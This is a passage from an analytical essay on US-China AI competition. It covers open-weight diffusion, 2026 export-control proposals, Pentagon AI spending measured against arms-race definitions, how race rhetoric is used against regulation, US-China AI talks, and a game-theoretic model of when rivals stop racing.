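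The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already weighed these costs and benefits in a 2017 paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He expected the short-term effects of openness to be mostly good, since more people could use the technology. In the longer term, sharing safety techniques and being open about goals still seemed good to him, but publishing source code and scientific results could tighten competition just as developers were about to build advanced AI. A developer might then win by skipping precautions that took time. As Emery and colleagues note, Bostrom also thought that competitive pressure could lead firms or states to close off their work entirely and so escape outside scrutiny.

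Bostrom's worry and Gan's result can both be right because they concern different degrees of openness. If labs publish everything at once, nobody can be first. If they publish most of their science but keep the last steps private, several labs may end up close together, each with a chance of being first, which is the situation where Bostrom expected danger. More openness could therefore worsen a race before easing it. On this view, how close AI developers are to full publication matters a great deal.

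### How open AI is in late 2026

Open-weight models have spread. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that developers around the world have been turning to Chinese models as a cheaper alternative to American ones. According to the title of a chart that Saillofest (2026) ran in October in *Pékin prépare un contrôle inédit sur l'exportation de ses modèles d'IA*, the performance gap between American and Chinese models had closed.

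Such comparisons cover only models outsiders can test, so they cannot rule out a lead in unreleased ones. A small gap may make a decisive race more dangerous, so it is not evidence that the race is over.

Governments have also begun to restrict access to models themselves. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign parties from using two AI models, according to the Shenzhen Commerce Development Promotion Center's *Weekly Report on Trade Measures and Legal Services* (2026). The issue of 6 July reported that the department had revoked an export-control order on the core models of the American company Anthropic. The episode shows how quickly a government can close and reopen access to a model that its owner has not published. Controls on hardware have lasted longer. According to the bulletin's August summary, the American export-control bureau's report for 2025 showed stricter licensing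 for China, with chipmaking equipment a priority for coordination with allies.

On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and its Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted technology exports. The additions cover large models, AI agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public had until 15 November to comment, but companies immediately had to start registering exports of these technologies, including licenses for use abroad.

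Under the draft, the ministry exempts technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. For new open-source releases, it plans automatic licenses, granted more or less on filing, according to Xie and Huang (2026) in Xinhua's *Commerce Ministry Explains the Revised Export Catalogue*. Running a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, though companies that use their own cloud there could also get an automatic license. Giving foreigners access through an app or an API, an interface that lets other software use the model, would not count as an export.

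Saillofest asked whether the plan would end large open-source models from China, and so far it has not. *China won't stop its AI from going global* cites a social media account affiliated with state television, which reported that within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed the registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. But even if the government grants licenses automatically now, it could later refuse them, so Chinese developers may no longer be able to decide alone whether to release their next model openly.

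Beijing's reasons are partly about safety. The list would ban exports of AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and restrict exports of AI that helps find software vulnerabilities. In Ifeng's *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on the Revised Export Catalogue* (2026), the ministry says one aim is to prevent "improper diffusion" and denies targeting any country. It also promises to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced. This may be because older tools are less dangerous, but a government trying to protect a lead would do the same.

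The trade press also saw competition in the plan. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) emphasized that the controls focus on the strongest systems, and AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) described them as covering tools that Beijing considers vital to its competition with Washington. According to Xie and Huang, the ministry would also make exports easier for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. Members would then get a non-rival good on better terms than everyone else, as in a club.

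The argument from openness therefore holds for algorithms and weights that developers have already published, since rivals can use them and no government can effectively recall them. It does not hold for chips, unreleased models or research that labs keep private, and both governments now claim authority over what crosses their borders. Diffusion makes it hard for one country to own AI permanently, which counts against the idea that one country will simply win. But a development race requires only a lead that is valuable while it lasts, and current openness does not rule that out.

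## Military use, rivalry and cooperation since 2019

The models show that pressure to race is possible, but the record since 2019 is needed to judge how important AI has become to armed forces, how the arms-race framing has affected policy, and whether the talks Hwang and Pascal wanted were achievable.

### Spending and the definition of an arms race

The defense analyst Paul Scharre returned to the race narrative in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), two years after he first attacked it. He drew on the scholar Heather Roff, who had written that the framing "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". He again compared AI with electricity, then applied a definition of an arms race that Michael Wallace had proposed in 1979. Wallace defined it as abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more countries at once, caused by their rivalry and not by domestic factors.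 Military budgets normally grow by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10 percent, and sometimes by 20 to 25.

Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably met every part of the definition except the one on spending, since they have roughly comparable capabilities and shape their policies around each other. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1 percent and called the rivalry an "adoption competition", won by the military that learns to use the technology.

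The latest requested figures are much larger. In April 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, requested $1.45 trillion for fiscal year 2027. The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $46 billion for AI computing infrastructure, $2.4 billion for classified work on "AI-enabled deterrence" and $0.5 billion for other AI projects. Together these are 3.4 percent of the request, nearly five times the share that Scharre cited. Adding $53.6 billion for drones would bring the total to 7.1 percent, but much of that money has little to do with AI. It includes $14.4 billion for defenses against drones and $13.5 billion for logistics. The comparison with 2020 is rough, because Bloomberg counted research and the new figures include data centers.

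The whole request was 42 percent larger than the current budget, far above Wallace's threshold, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). But the AI and drone money listed above depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. In November Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defense spending panel, said that Congress had run out of time for reconciliation and that the total would probably be closer to $1 trillion (Beinart, *Coons*, 2026). A 42 percent rise to about $1.5 trillion implies a current budget of about $1.06 trillion, so the final budget could show no growth at all.

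Some of the money may still be provided in another way. Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027* moves nearly $69 billion of the one-time requests into the regular spending bill. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department would consider giving up some traditional weapons to buy cheap autonomous ones if reconciliation failed (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). This exposes a weakness in Scharre's test, because if both countries moved money from ships to autonomous weapons in response to each other, they would be in an arms race in those weapons, yet their total budgets might hardly grow.

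Wallace's definition of an arms race requires both American and Chinese spending to surge because of rivalry, so a large American increase alone would not be enough. Much of the 2027 request has other causes. It includes $47 billion for munitions and $113 billion for the defense industry, and it followed the start of a costly war with Iran. The 2021 verdict therefore still holds under Wallace's definition, although the sums are no longer trivial.

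Scharre did not find this verdict reassuring. He thought "security dilemma" was a better name for the situation, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make others less safe, and they respond. If one military lets machines make decisions faster than people can, its rivals may feel compelled to do the same, until leaders can no longer keep a war from escalating. He called this an "arms race in speed", using a looser meaning of the term, borrowed from biology, that does not require a surge in spending.

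### Whether AI still matters "only incrementally"

Pascal and Hwang expected AI to improve drones and battlefield awareness, though probably only incrementally. They were right about where it would be used. Arbel and Tokson write in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that both sides in the war in Ukraine use drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission. The pace of change is harder to reconcile with their forecast. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026), an American general told reporters that drones and the defenses against them now evolve in weeks instead of years. But many of those drones still have human pilots, so their success is only partly due to AI.

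Hacking provides stronger evidence against the forecast. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organizations so that they could secure their own software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but thought the practical gain in finding such flaws was unclear.

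A model seven months ahead of trend in April has abilities that models on the trend would have reached by about November. So the jump matters less than the trend, which was already steep. The restriction on models of this class also did not last long. In June Anthropic released one for general use, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026).

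AI's effect on cyber operations can no longer be described as "only incrementally" changing them. A developer judged that a commercial model, not built as a weapon, was too dangerous to sell openly. That is a bigger change than a better drone or a clearer picture of the battlefield. The claim that AI is not a strategic weapon has held up better. Arbel and Tokson point out that many of China's nuclear systems are not networked and would be hard to disable by hacking. No public evidence shows that Mythos or any other model could disable them.

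### Whether race talk causes racing

Stefka Schmid and three colleagues studied how governments themselves describe the competition. They analyzed 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union, asking what each government thought it could gain, whom it worked with, what motivated it and what it took AI to be. Schmid, Diehl and Reuter summarize the results in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* ("The Dangerous Image of the 'AI Arms Race'"):

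- The governments wavered between treating AI as a contest that only one side can win and as something from which all can gain.
- They relied on networks of companies, universities and agencies, which each government organized in its own way.
- They wanted prosperity and status as well as security.
- They sometimes described AI as a weapon, as in a Chinese reference to "killer bees", but more often as a key technology for the whole economy.

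Schmid and colleagues therefore prefer the term "geopolitical innovation race", which allows for both competition and cooperation. According to PEASEC's *Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, a notice from their research group, countries rarely use the opportunities they have to cooperate across borders. "Geopolitical innovation race" fits the documents better than "arms race", but it still describes a development race. Strategy papers also show how governments want to appear, and those cited in the summary date from 2017 to 2021, before the current surge in military interest.

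Companies and politicians have used talk of an AI race to argue against regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the argument to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 California's legislators considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its 2025 comments on the federal government's AI plan, and did so in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules.

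In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. This argument does not always succeed. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters defended as necessary to beat China, but the ban did not become law.

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced a strategy in January 2026 to build an "AI-first" fighting force, according to the University of Notre Dame's Kroc Institute. Arbel and Tokson quote him as saying that military AI will be a race in which "speed wins", and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". His policy makes the same trade of safety for speed that the race models describe.

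Defenders of arms-race language can reply, with good reason, that the rivalry is real and the words merely describe it. In 2017 China's government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of using some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities by training on the models' answers. In the formal models of AI competition, rivals race because of what they stand to gain or lose, whatever anyone calls it.

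China's goal in the race is less clear. Many American officials have assumed it is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. Transformer notes that China's main plan for AI does not mention AGI and focuses on spreading applications through the economy. The government has not pooled the country's computing power, which a serious state effort to build AGI would probably require. Several heads of Chinese AI companies say they want AGI, but their companies spend far less than their American rivals. The two countries may therefore be rivals in AI without both racing to build AGI.

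The same framing has also been used to support opposite policies. Officials under President Biden cited the race as a reason to keep advanced chips from China. David Sacks, who became President Trump's AI adviser, argued that America would win the race if the world, including China, ran on American technology. A belief compatible with both policies cannot by itself explain either. People may invoke the race because it is the argument that works best in Washington for policies they already want.

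To show that the framing causes racing, researchers would need cases in which the words change but the rivalry does not. They could give legislators identical facts about Chinese AI, call the situation an arms race for half of them and an innovation race for the rest, and compare how many in each group support safety testing. They could also repeat Fernández Domingos and Han's laboratory game with the same payoffs under different names. Outside the laboratory, the best evidence would be records showing that Chinese planners raised a budget or dropped a safety rule because of an American speech, when American capabilities had not changed. If budgets and rules follow the rival's capabilities whatever politicians say, the framing accompanies the race but does not cause it.

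Nobody appears to have published evidence of this kind. Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of a race may create one, because each country's investment looks aggressive to the other, but they do not test the idea. Haste alone would not prove it either, because a military can cut corners without pressure from a foreign rival. Scharre describes how the developers of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The program's manager blamed the rush to meet a funding deadline.

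### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Hwang and Pascal's first recommendation, official talks on military AI and safety, was partly carried out five years later. When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. It was a statement of principle, with no way to check whether either side kept to it.

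The next American administration took a more competitive approach. In July 2025 it published an AI plan titled "Winning the Race", declaring at the start that the United States is in a race for "global dominance". Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant there said the opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is the effect Pascal and Hwang feared, though it is one person's account.

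Yet after a summit in September 2026, the same US administration announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

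Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders at the Shenzhen talks had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This is the most specific result of the talks and would go well beyond the nuclear statement of 2024. It is also the least certain, because no written statement released after the talks contained it, as Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026).

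This record counts against the strong version of Hwang and Pascal's claim, that a government that frames AI as an arms race will not cooperate. The Trump administration used that framing and cooperated at the same time. A weaker version of the claim is still consistent with the record, since neither summit is reported to have produced the joint projects that Hwang and Pascal also recommended.

### Why talks could matter

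Non-binding talks can still change what each side expects of the other. In *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026), Fudenberg and Koh show how much these expectations matter. In their model, two firms advance a technology until they choose to stop, and neither can restart after stopping. The risk of disaster lasts until both have stopped. In the case used to study trust, each firm would rather stop if its rival stops too, but a firm that stops alone falls behind and is still in danger. Firms learn that a rival has stopped only after a delay. Each also fears that its rival may be a "crazy type" that will never stop. Trust is the probability that the rival is not this type.

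The results fall into three ranges:

- With low trust, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Even two firms that would both gladly stop together keep going.
- With intermediate trust, both firms stopping at once is an equilibrium, and so is racing until disaster.
- With high trust, racing forever becomes less likely as trust grows.

In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, the disaster rate is 1 per year if time is measured in years. If a firm takes four years on average to notice that its rival has stopped, trust counts as low below about 7 percent and high above about 30 percent under their formulas. These thresholds are low because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing forever in the example, so they don't show how much trust real governments need.

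Faster detection does not always help. The table shows why, using the same example with trust at about 8 percent. The values are multiples of a firm's current yearly profit.

| Average delay | Stop together now | Keep going until the rival's stop is confirmed | Stop first | Race forever | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 | Stopping together or racing |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 | Only racing |
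| 3 months | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 | Racing forever is no longer certain |

With a delay of four years, waiting for proof is so harmful to a firm that it does better to stop at the agreed time. With a delay of one year, waiting is less harmful and beats stopping together. Each firm then waits for the other and the agreement collapses, because stopping first is worse for a firm than racing. With a delay of three months, a rational rival would notice and follow so quickly that stopping first becomes worthwhile. Even then, the chance that two rational firms never stop could be as high as 56 percent, though it would be at most 7 percent if trust rose to 20 percent.

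Unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, governments can resume a program they have stopped. Fudenberg and Koh expect that threats to resume could either prolong a race or help sustain an early stop. Their model also takes trust as given, so it cannot show whether a summit creates trust.

It does suggest what to look for in the new dialogue. If each government sees the other as a rival that will never stop, both may race even though both would prefer not to. Talks could help by making that belief less common, or by setting a date on which both sides stop. If trust is low, better but still slow inspections could backfire by encouraging each side to wait for the other. A channel for reporting incidents may build some trust, but reporting accidents does not show that a government has slowed down.
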